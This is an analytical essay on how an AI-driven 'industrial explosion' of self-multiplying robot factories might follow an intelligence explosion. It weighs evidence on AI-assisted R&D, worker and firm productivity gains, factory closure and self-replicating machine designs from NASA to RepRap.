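# The industrial explosion: how robot factories could multiply after an intelligence explosion, and how fast

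## What an industrial explosion is, and why it would follow an intelligence explosion

An industrial explosion is a proposed period of very rapid growth in physical production, driven by machines that build more and better machines. It would begin once artificial intelligence (AI) could direct the work that people now do in mines, in factories and on building sites, and robots could then carry it out. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) set out the idea in *The Industrial Explosion*, a note for the research organisation Forethought. They call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

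The name "industrial explosion" echoes the older term "intelligence explosion", which means a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an explosion would then unquestionably follow. Usage has since drifted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) keeps the term for the mathematical case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time, while Davidson and Hadshar use it in the looser sense given here. The related phrase "recursive self-improvement" is used even more loosely. Two of Cunningham's team complain in a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to fully autonomous growth.

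Factories cannot multiply by themselves today because every new one needs staff. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, treats this as the constraint that has always held back physical production, because an economy can make more machines but cannot manufacture workers. Full automation, in which machines can do every task in production, would remove this constraint. Robots would mine and smelt the ore, machine the parts, assemble more robots and build a second factory for them to run, and the two factories could then build two more.

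Davidson and Hadshar picture an array of actuators, spread over many plants, that reproduces as a whole without any single robot copying itself. An actuator is any machine or machine part that moves or shapes matter, from a robot arm to an excavator. These actuators would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Many of the early robots might have a human shape, since most existing equipment suits human bodies, but designers would have good reason to abandon that shape later.

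A stock that grows at a constant continuous rate g per year has a doubling time of 0.693/g years, so at a rate of 0.7 per year it doubles in about a year. (A continuous rate compounds throughout the year, so a rate of 0.7 raises the stock by about 100 per cent in a year, not 70.) At its recent pace of roughly 3 per cent a year, the world economy would double in about 23 years. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy using present-day methods would double in about one year.

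Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots and other actuators then replace those workers, and factories build more factories without human labor. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures faster than large machines could.

### Why physical growth would start later and run slower

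Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to follow the intelligence explosion because they expect AI to master cognitive tasks before physical ones. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work does. It also leaves documents and meeting notes that a model can learn from, whereas data on how people handle objects is expensive to collect. And software research happens entirely on computers, so it avoids the delays and obstacles of physical work.

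They argue for a slower pace partly because robots take longer to copy than AI models. Once a developer has trained a powerful model, it can run millions of copies in parallel, whereas a company that had just perfected a humanoid robot would need years to produce millions of them. The next generation also takes longer, because building a complex factory from scratch takes longer than the months needed to train an AI system.

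They also compare rates of improvement. They estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while the efficiency of robot technology doubles perhaps every one to four years. For robots they cite Goldman Sachs, which had forecast that costs would fall by 15 to 20 per cent a year (a doubling of efficiency in three to four years) but found a recent fall of 40 per cent a year (a doubling in 1.4 years). At that recent rate, robots were improving faster than chips, but AI still improves faster overall because gains in chips and algorithms multiply. If chips double every two years and algorithms every year, the useful computation per dollar doubles every eight months.

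Newer figures mostly widen that lead. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates in which algorithmic efficiency triples each year for pretraining, the first and largest phase of training a language model, which means it doubles roughly every eight months. For the whole development process, efficiency rises between 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, with doubling times from roughly seven months to under four. The total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, though this measures the number of chips, not how much each one improves. One estimate in the collection is lower. Hans Gundlach and co-authors put pretraining gains at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones, which correspond to doubling times of nine and twenty months.

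Binder's 2026 figures for robots give prices but no trend. The G1, a humanoid about the size of a child, costs roughly $13,500 from its maker Unitree, while Tesla's reported target for the adult-sized Optimus is $20,000. Neither price narrows the range of one to four years. The copying argument is therefore stronger than the comparison of rates, because it would hold even if robots improved as quickly as software.

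### Whether an intelligence explosion has begun

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes an explosion in AI progress from progress that is merely fast. It uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares how strongly AI feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below. A system can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid even below 1.

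Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure something close to this. In their model, an acceleration sustains itself, with no growth in staff or computing power, if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They set it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- the response of AI capability to better algorithms, about 6.5 when they measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
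- the response of research effort to more capable AI, for which they found almost no direct evidence.

The unknown quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. To estimate the actual figure roughly, they used a survey in which staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a fourfold productivity gain. Claude had climbed 16 points over the same period, so the gain comes to about 9 per cent per point. That is below the threshold, and they think the survey answer is too high. They add that the return appears to be rising, and in the July note for METR two of them say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

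Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their finding that benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They tentatively estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

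This is the best outside evidence so far, but it is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Lorica's estimates of the effect range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, with an estimate of 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

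The laboratories' own numbers look more dramatic. Anthropic says that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview of its coding tool, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The employees probably overestimate their gains, and something other than their labour, such as computing power for experiments, probably also limits the pace.

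People also still direct the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes AI agents that write code and run experiments while humans set the research priorities and judge the results. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's finding as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though the pace could by default accelerate further (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). So AI is very likely speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, but nobody has shown that the process would keep accelerating without more people and more chips.

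### Whether the first explosion is necessary for the second

Binder's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and explicitly excludes both new technologies and self-improvement to superintelligence. An economy that can build its own workers grows by building more of them, even without new ideas. His calculation would apply equally well if ordinary progress reached human-level AI in, say, 2040, without an intelligence explosion. An industrial explosion requires AI with a certain level of capability, and an intelligence explosion is one way to reach that level, perhaps the fastest.

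An intelligence explosion would not guarantee an industrial one either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI could improve rapidly at tasks with quick, checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, while remaining poor at much of what a factory needs. AI progress would then accelerate with little effect on physical production.

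How long the gap between the two explosions would be depends on how soon AI could control robots well, which is disputed. Davidson and Hadshar stress the scarcity of physical data. Binder replies, in effect, that an AI able to do every remote job would already have learned the real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction needed to operate machinery. He points out that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s and have performed surgery by remote control, which suggests that the lack of a competent controller has long limited machines more than their hardware has. His argument is persuasive for an AI that can do every remote job, but less so for the systems likely to come before it, which may automate AI research years before they can fit a pipe. Even if Binder is right, someone still has to build the robots, so the physical loop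 would start from a small base and run more slowly.

The industrial loop can be robust even if it is slow. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill argue in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Binder's model suggests one reason. Software improves through discoveries, which tend to get harder to make, so the loop can fizzle out. By contrast, a second factory can reuse the first one's plans, and it need not be much harder to build until minerals or energy run short.

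### How industry would feed back into computing power

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, dismisses talk of AI improving itself as nonsense. He told Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system cannot improve recursively unless it can also enhance its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This objection has some force against an explosion driven purely by software, but an industrial explosion would supply both the better hardware and the real-world testing.

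Algorithmic progress may depend on hardware more than the usual estimates imply. Gundlach and co-authors found that past algorithmic progress mostly benefited very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this dependence with a deliberately extreme formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is smaller than T, so if training compute is fixed, capability cannot exceed T². Under such conditions, an intelligence explosion would stall once better algorithms could get no more out of the existing chips, and would resume only when more chips were available.

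The wider economy would supply more chips. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more computing power, which in turn makes AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even without algorithmic progress, although they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Davidson and Hadshar similarly argue that automated factories would rapidly increase the world's supply of both energy and computing power.

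The stock of AI chips now doubles every seven months, faster than Binder's entire automated economy would. This is possible because AI hardware is a small part of world production and can draw money, electricity and builders away from other uses. But no sector can indefinitely outgrow the economy that supplies it, and Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and general economic growth among the possible constraints. An industrial explosion would loosen these constraints because machines would also build the power stations, chip plants and data centres. The growth of computing power would then depend on how fast factories could multiply.

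## First stage: AI systems directing human workers

In the first stage, which needs no new machines, AI systems would take over the planning and much of the judgement while people kept lifting, fitting and welding. Because this requires only cognitive skill from the AI, Davidson and Hadshar expect it to arrive before automated factories.

In their account, workers would wear sensors, perhaps just a phone with a camera and microphone, and an AI would follow the work and give each person specific advice. If a technician picked up the wrong gasket, for example, the system could stop her before she closed the pump. The same recordings would show where a factory loses time, so AI could also redesign the process. On a large building project, it could track hundreds of workers and change the plan when a delivery came late. People whose office work AI had taken over could move to manual jobs. They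 would probably need the instruction most, since many would start as novices.

### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a roughly tenfold rise in physical output. They multiply factors of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for a larger manual workforce, which gives 12, and round this to about 10.

Davidson and Hadshar base the first factor on studies of how much output varies between people in the same job. In one study, mostly of manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the mean. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times the mean. The same figure from a second study is 1.9. Only about one worker in 740 is that far above the mean, so using a factor of 2 means assuming that AI could make the average worker as productive as a very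 rare one, or slightly more so. Davidson and Hadshar think AI might raise workers above today's best, because even the best may fall short of what a human body can do.

For firms, the paper uses a level only two standard deviations above the mean, which is between 1.7 and 3.7 times the mean, depending on the study. It stops there because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but, without advanced robots, would be much slower to improve its equipment. The paper offers no data for the last factor, only the claim that office workers switching to manual work "could easily" double total output.

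### How much better the best workers are

David Manheim objected that the estimate's conclusion depends entirely on assuming that worker output is normally distributed. If output is fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, the best workers may be many times better than average. He added that most studies measure work in which nobody could be extremely productive. For instance, a worker on a fixed-speed assembly line cannot produce ten times as much as the next person.

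Benjamin Todd, who has reviewed research on how much people differ in productivity, replied that studies usually find a normal distribution, even when they measure output objectively. He had seen clearly skewed distributions only in relatively elite knowledge work. He conceded that the true spread could be wider, because studies miss effects such as a worker's influence on team morale.

Davidson and Hadshar cite a study that found a far wider spread in productivity, in a footnote to a separate calculation about robots. In that study, workers one standard deviation up are twice as productive as the median worker, those two up are 7 times as productive, and those three up are 25 times as productive. If manual work had a similar spread, a factor of 2 would be much too low.

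But a wide spread between workers helps only if instruction can close it. One repairer may find a fault in ten minutes while a colleague swaps parts all day. The difference is mainly knowledge, and an AI could pass most of that on. A bricklayer's speed depends more on years of physical practice. So Manheim is right that 2 is not a ceiling, but it looks high for routine manual work.

### How much of the gap between firms AI could close

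The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024) reports that within the average manufacturing industry in 2021, a plant at the 75th percentile of labor productivity produced about 2.6 times as much per hour worked as a plant at the 25th. The ratio was about 1.7 for total factor productivity, which divides output by all inputs combined, including machinery and materials.

These ratios can be converted into the form Davidson and Hadshar use if the logarithm of productivity is roughly normal within an industry, as the Bureau describes it. A plant two standard deviations above the mean then has about 3.2 times the average output per hour, but only about 2.0 times the average total factor productivity. Their factor of 3 is therefore reasonable for output per hour. But some plants produce more per hour because they have more machinery or buy in more finished parts. An AI that directs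 workers supplies neither, so a factor of 2 is the better starting point.

Better management would close only part of that gap. For *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019), Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to survey about 35,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and again in 2015. They asked 16 questions about how plants monitor production, set targets and reward staff, and used the answers to score each plant's management. The difference in management scores between the 10th and 90th percentiles could account for about 22 per cent of the difference in productivity between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Management, technology and workers' education together accounted for about 44 per cent.

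Binder, drawing on the same study, assumes AI could close only about a third of the gap between plants. He attributes the rest to pricing, location and measurement error. If AI could close between a third and 44 per cent of the factor-of-2 gap, measured on a log scale, the gain from better-run firms would be only a factor of 1.3 to 1.4.

These shares come from correlations, and the link between management and productivity weakens as the comparisons get stricter. Across all plants, a management score 0.1 higher goes with 14.5 per cent more output per worker. Among plants in the same industry with similar machinery, materials, size and education, the difference is about 2 per cent. When a single plant's score rises by 0.1 over five years, the difference is about 0.8 per cent. Errors in the score probably explain part of this decline, because they matter more when researchers compare a plant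 only with itself, so the true effect could be larger than 0.8 per cent.

The survey also gives some support to Davidson and Hadshar's argument. About 40 per cent of the variation in management is between plants of the same firm, so many firms already have better practices in one plant than in another. Good practices also seem to spread when managers change jobs. When a county attracted a very large new plant, management improved in the plants already there, but only in industries that often exchange managers with the new plant's industry. An AI that had learned to run a good plant could run every other plant in the firm without any manager having to move. It might also find methods that no existing plant uses, and studies of today's plants cannot measure the effects of those.

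### Why the factors do not simply multiply

Doubling both the number of workers and each worker's productivity would quadruple effective labour. Output would quadruple only if the amount of machinery did too, because a workshop with ten lathes cannot employ forty operators at once. In this stage, machinery mostly would not grow that fast.

Economists often represent this with the formula Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6, where Y is output, K is machinery and buildings, L is effective labour and A is total factor productivity. The exponent of 0.6 is an assumption, close to labour's usual share of income. With K and A fixed, quadrupling effective labour multiplies output by 4^0.6, or about 2.3. Better management raises A, and output rises in proportion to A.

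The table applies this formula to the factors above. Each row after the first keeps the changes made in the rows before it.

| Assumption | Effective labour | Gain from better-run firms | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original factors, simply multiplied | 4× | 3× | 12× |
| Machinery stays fixed | 4× | 3× | 6.9× |
| Firm gap measured by total factor productivity | 4× | 2.04× | 4.7× |
| AI closes 44 per cent of that gap | 4× | 1.37× | 3.1× |
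| Manual workforce grows by half instead of doubling | 3× | 1.37× | 2.6× |

The last row matters because doubling the number of manual workers requires an equal number of people outside manual work who are able and willing to switch. If two thirds of a country's workers already do manual jobs, moving everyone else into them would raise the number of manual workers by only half.

Extra shifts could push the totals back up by as much as 32 per cent if the new workers ran existing machines at night, doubling the use a plant gets from them. But the worker and firm factors overlap. Some firms are more productive because they employ better workers, so multiplying the two factors counts that advantage twice. A three- to fivefold gain is easier to defend than a tenfold one.

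### What happened when plants and novices got expert help

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested better management directly in *Does Management Matter?*, an experiment that gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. The trial began in 2008 with 17 large firms around Mumbai that had 28 plants between them, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by IPA, a nonprofit that studies anti-poverty programmes.

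Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every firm. At 11 of the firms they stayed for another four months, working about 15 days a month in each plant, and helped managers introduce practices from a list of 38. The practices were basic, such as keeping the floor tidy, recording each defect by type and paying staff partly by performance. The plants had a lot to gain, because on average 19 per cent of their workforce did nothing but check and mend cloth.

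In the plants that received the full programme, quality defects fell by about half, output rose by 9.4 per cent, and productivity rose by 16.6 per cent within the first year. IPA reports an estimated profit increase of about $325,000 per plant per year, and the treated firms opened more new plants over the next three years than the others. These are large gains from a few months of advice, but a 17 per cent rise in productivity is far smaller than a threefold rise, even though the firms started well behind good practice elsewhere.

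When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, they found that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020, *Do Management Interventions Last?*). Managers had left, and directors had lacked the time to keep the changes going. The treated plants still used many more of the practices than the comparison plants. One of the researchers, writing for the World Bank, put the remaining gap at 19.7 percentage points. An earlier working paper of the same title (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) also reported a lasting gap in performance.

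An AI manager would not resign or run out of time, so it might maintain practices that human managers let lapse. It could also advise every worker on every shift, whereas the consultants visited each plant about 15 days a month. The trial is therefore better evidence of what ordinary good management achieves than of the most AI could add.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people do unfamiliar work with their hands. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading large language models (LLMs)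 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40 and 19 per cent respectively, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

The results on individual tasks were more promising. In cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy through several rounds of growth, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. This difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it. After the trial, they fitted a statistical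 model to the pooled results from all the tasks. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could slightly reduce the chance of success or increase it substantially.

The participants' experience suggests why the gain was small. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices could not always spot the mistakes. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

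This was very different from the supervision that Davidson and Hadshar describe. The participants had to notice that something was wrong, work out what to ask and type the question, whereas an AI with a camera could step in unprompted. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what a person sees, might convey manual skills better than text. They also note that newer biology models make fewer of the errors that held people back. But their participants closely resemble the office workers who would move to manual jobs in this first stage. Even with good written advice, most of them did not become competent technicians within eight weeks. This is a reason to doubt that such recruits would quickly reach the level of an average worker, let alone twice that level.

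### Why the gain would come only once

Even a threefold rise in output would equal about 37 years of growth at 3 per cent a year. If the rise took ten years, the economy would grow by nearly 12 per cent a year. This source of growth would then run out, because better direction can add little more once everyone who can do manual work is doing it, with good instruction and in a well-run firm.

Firms could invest the extra output in more machinery, but people would still have to run it. In the formula above, with labour fixed, each doubling of machinery raises output by only about 32 per cent (2^0.4 = 1.32), so growth would slow again, and a compounding loop could not start until robots could do the workers' jobs.

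This stage would still help prepare for that loop. A larger economy could afford to make more robots, and recordings of people at work could supply some of the physical training data that AI now lacks. Davidson and Hadshar expect demand for physical labour to push firms towards robots once human workers approach their limits.

People also get tired, need time to learn and can refuse. Davidson and Hadshar think that AI direction could in principle spread quite quickly, but that the actual speed will depend on human adaptability and regulation. They acknowledge that the extra productivity might come with less freedom for workers. Employers can also use a system that sees and hears everything a worker does to find reasons to discipline her, so unions might bargain over the monitoring and some people would quit. Wages might have to rise to attract enough former office workers, although Davidson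 and Hadshar note that a surge in the supply of manual labour could hold them down.

Labour law already affects how firms manage people. In 2012, Michigan and Indiana introduced "right-to-work" laws, which bar agreements that require workers to pay union fees. Bloom and colleagues found that plants in the two states then adopted more structured practices for pay, promotion and dismissal than plants in neighbouring states, but their other management practices hardly changed. Limits on AI supervision might also affect some practices more than others. A country that banned body-worn cameras at work could still let AI plan deliveries and redesign factories, but it would lose much of the gain from instructing each worker in real time.

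## Second stage: factories that can build more of themselves

In the second stage, robots also take over the manual work, and output can start to compound. But compounding requires much more than robots that can assemble robots.

A robot arm's motors contain copper wire, which requires a mine, a smelter and a wire mill. Its bearings require hardened steel and precision grinding machines. Its controller requires a chip plant, with lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Each of these machines has parts of its own, and all of them need electricity. So a whole network of mines, smelters, chip plants, machine shops and power stations has to replicate.

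Every machine needs other machines to make it, so the list of machines can keep growing. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which reports a 1980 summer study, explains when the list stops growing. Suppose each part on the list adds an average of r new parts, because making it takes extra equipment. A list that starts with N parts then grows to N × (1 + r + r² + …). If r is 1 or more, the list grows forever. If r is below 1, it stops at N/(1 − r), so 10,000 parts become 20,000 when r is 0.5 and 100,000 when r is 0.9. Since one lathe can make many kinds of part, r should eventually fall below 1. The world economy already has a complete list, because its factories make all the machinery they use, with people operating it. The NASA team did not know how small a machine economy could be and still do the same.

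The network can grow without copying every one of its parts. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) avoid the term "self-replicator" for this reason in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. In their plan for industry on the Moon, one site could make all the computer chips and ship them to the others, as happens on Earth. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) defines doubling as twice the mass, energy production and machine production, without requiring an exact replica.

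### Why 95 per cent closure still leaves growth tied to outsiders

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system can make for itself. Ellery (2016), in *Are self-replicating machines feasible?*, explains that full closure is strict because the factory must make all its components and every tool needed to make them. NASA's team also included the information needed to control the work. They distinguished between being able to make a part at all, making enough of it and making it fast enough.

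Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 95 tonnes of a copy of itself in a year and has to import the other 5. If its supplier can deliver only 5 tonnes a year, the factory gains 100 tonnes every year and weighs 1,100 tonnes after ten years. A factory that needed no imports and doubled every year would weigh 102,400 tonnes by then. To keep up, the first factory would need its imports to double every year, from 5 tonnes in the first year to 2,560 in the tenth.

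A system with closure c that can import M tonnes a year can add at most M/(1 − c) tonnes a year. That is 20 times M at 95 per cent closure and 100 times M at 99 per cent. Higher closure lets the system get much bigger before imports limit it, but after that it can grow no faster in the long run than the supply of imports. If that supply grows by 3 per cent a year, the system's long-run growth is also limited to 3 per cent a year.

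Metzger and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled a lunar industry that makes everything except its chips. The mass of chips that rockets must deliver grows exponentially, and within a few decades even these tiny parts cost too much to launch.

A percentage by weight can also understate the problem. A chip weighs almost nothing, but the equipment that makes it is heavy and complicated, so the last few per cent of the parts may require a large share of the machinery.

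On Earth, a new robot industry could buy the parts it cannot make from the rest of the economy, outbidding other customers while it was small. The world economy has no outside supplier, but it already makes all its own parts. The only input it cannot manufacture is workers, so human labour plays the role of the missing 5 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to any tasks that robots cannot learn.

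### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's lunar factory

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study seriously whether a machine could reproduce. In a 1951 paper he described a machine that floats in a "sea" of spare parts and carries a tape of instructions. Following the tape, it picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones until it has built a second machine. It then copies the tape and gives the copy to the new machine. This design answers an old objection that a self-reproducing machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine first follows it as instructions and then copies it without interpreting it.

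This account was informal, so von Neumann also worked out a mathematical version on an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern on this grid could carry out any computation, build any pattern of a certain class and reproduce itself. His proof removes the logical objection but doesn't address the engineering. The floating machine doesn't have to make its own parts, and the more complete those parts are, the less significant its reproduction is. NASA's team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot.

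NASA's team instead proposed a factory that would start from raw lunar soil. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon and unfold over a year into a factory 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig the soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and other machines would cast parts and assemble them, all under a roof of solar cells. The factory would then make 100 tonnes of its own components every year.

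The mass and the replication time were both working assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. When they estimated the components separately, the total came to 63 to 146 tonnes, which is consistent with that assumption. Their estimates of the power required ran from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, a 24-fold range, and they called all these numbers crude.

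They also noticed that replication time and doubling time can differ. If every factory builds its own copy in a year, the number of factories doubles each year. If all existing factories instead work together on one new factory at a time, two factories finish the third in six months, three finish the fourth in four months, and each new factory starts helping sooner. The number then grows about 2.7-fold a year, which cuts the doubling time from 12 months to about 8. The team projects that after ten working years there would be 512 factories if they work separately and 12,367 if they work together.

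### What the NASA study showed about closure

The NASA study's figure of 90 to 96 per cent closure comes from earlier work on space factories that were not meant to copy themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent, known as "vitamin parts", included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The team's own calculation covered only chemical elements. They calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process to get everything in one kilogram of product. The result was 2,984 kilograms for a factory made from the 84 elements that American industry uses, and 45 kilograms for their own design, which used 18 elements. In both cases, 14 kilograms or less was enough for 90 per cent closure. Most of the digging would therefore be for rare elements that make up a small share of the product, so a designer can greatly reduce it by avoiding those elements or importing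 them.

The factory also has to shape the elements into parts. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. Its designers thought four basic processes could make most of them: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour as thin sheets, drawing molten rock into fibre, and cutting with lasers. One casting robot would have to shape a mould every 30 seconds. To prove that the factory could make all its parts, the team would have had to list every screw and spring, which they thought would take tens of thousands of hours. They offered a plausibility argument instead, and treated electronics production separately.

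### Later designs and the parts they import

Most later designs treat electronics as the hard part, but they handle it differently. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) give up on full closure. Their small spacecraft would carry a stock of chips for its descendants and make about 70 per cent of its mass from material found in space. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* describes a similar compromise by Yordanov and Sotirov, who keep the imported processors and precision instruments in one protected central hub. Both approaches require far less machinery at the start, but the supply of chips limits the number of copies.

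Metzger and colleagues aim for full closure in steps. They would first send simple equipment to the Moon, where it would build a second generation that is cruder still, and 2.5 times as heavy because of poor alloys. Later generations would improve, with the third making 90 per cent of its electronics, the fourth 95 per cent, the fifth 99 per cent and the sixth all of them. In their model, this takes as little as 12 tonnes of equipment landed over about 20 years, or 41 tonnes if the industry expands as fast as it can.

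Their model is sensitive to how fast its machines make parts. The 3D printers of the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At 0.1 kilograms an hour, a 300-kilogram printer needs 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous printing, to produce its own weight, and it also has to make parts for everything else. At that speed, each generation might take ten years to build the next. Metzger and colleagues therefore suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in them, which would be much faster. Ordinary factories already cast or stamp parts instead of printing them when they need thousands of identical ones.

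Designers can also reduce what the factory needs. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a system that must make its own parts should use simple machines made from common minerals, even where more sophisticated ones would perform better. This argument applies less on Earth, where a global supply chain already provides rare materials and advanced chips.

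### What engineers have built so far

Nobody has built a machine or a factory that can copy itself from raw materials without human help. According to Borgue and Hein, the self-replicating robots that existed by 2020 assembled copies of themselves from prefabricated parts, much as von Neumann's floating machine would.

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer designed to print parts for more 3D printers, came closer in one respect because it makes some of its own parts from plastic feedstock. *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, which assesses the first version, estimates that design changes could soon raise the share of its own parts that the printer can make to 67 per cent. New tool heads for resin, flexible polymer and conductive alloy might later raise it to 94 per cent. The remaining parts include motors, some of the electronics and the heating element, much like the parts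 the lunar designs import.

*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) estimated that about 4,500 of the machines had appeared in two and a half years. This rapid growth depended on people to obtain the other parts and assemble the printers. Few owners used their printers to make more printers. Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) points out that a mass-produced printer costs much less than one printed at home, because large factories have economies of scale.

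RepRap is therefore better evidence for an industrial network than for a self-copying machine. A general-purpose printer can make many things, but slowly. Printing printers at home became uneconomic because specialised factories can each make one thing cheaply and trade it for the rest. An industrial explosion would probably use the same division of labour.

### From mixed crews to full automation

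Davidson and Hadshar expect automation to spread gradually. Today, people direct production and share the physical work with specialised robots. Once AI directs production, robots would take over more and more of the physical tasks, and people would keep those where they have a comparative advantage. Suppose a robot can weld five times as fast as a person but can thread cables only slightly faster. While robots are scarce, a firm does best to use them all for welding and have people thread the cables. Once robots are plentiful, the firm can use them for both. Many of the early robots might work in robot factories, since making more robots would be valuable.

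People could also run the machines remotely. NASA's team noted that workers on Earth could operate the lunar factory directly or supervise a computer that handled routine tasks. The factory would still physically copy itself, although people would control it. On Earth, remote operation would also produce recordings that developers could use to train robots. But if every robot needs an operator, the number of robots in use cannot outgrow the number of operators, so remote control cannot sustain an explosion. The guided factory of 2021 has this limit, because its team of astronauts has to grow with it.

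Humanoid robots fit workplaces designed for people, so a firm could use them to automate one job at a time without rebuilding the plant. Later designs could drop the human shape. Binder notes, for example, that a power tool needs no handle or trigger if a factory can bolt it directly to a robot arm. He expects the workforce of an automated economy to consist of arms on factory floors, self-driving cranes and excavators, and manipulators on mobile bases.

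In some industries, specialised machines will come before humanoid robots. Mining companies in Australia already use driverless trucks, as the computer scientist Toby Walsh describes in IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). Where one large machine does most of a job, automating the machine is easier than replacing its driver with a robot. Humanoids make more sense for varied work in cramped places designed for people, such as maintenance in an old factory.

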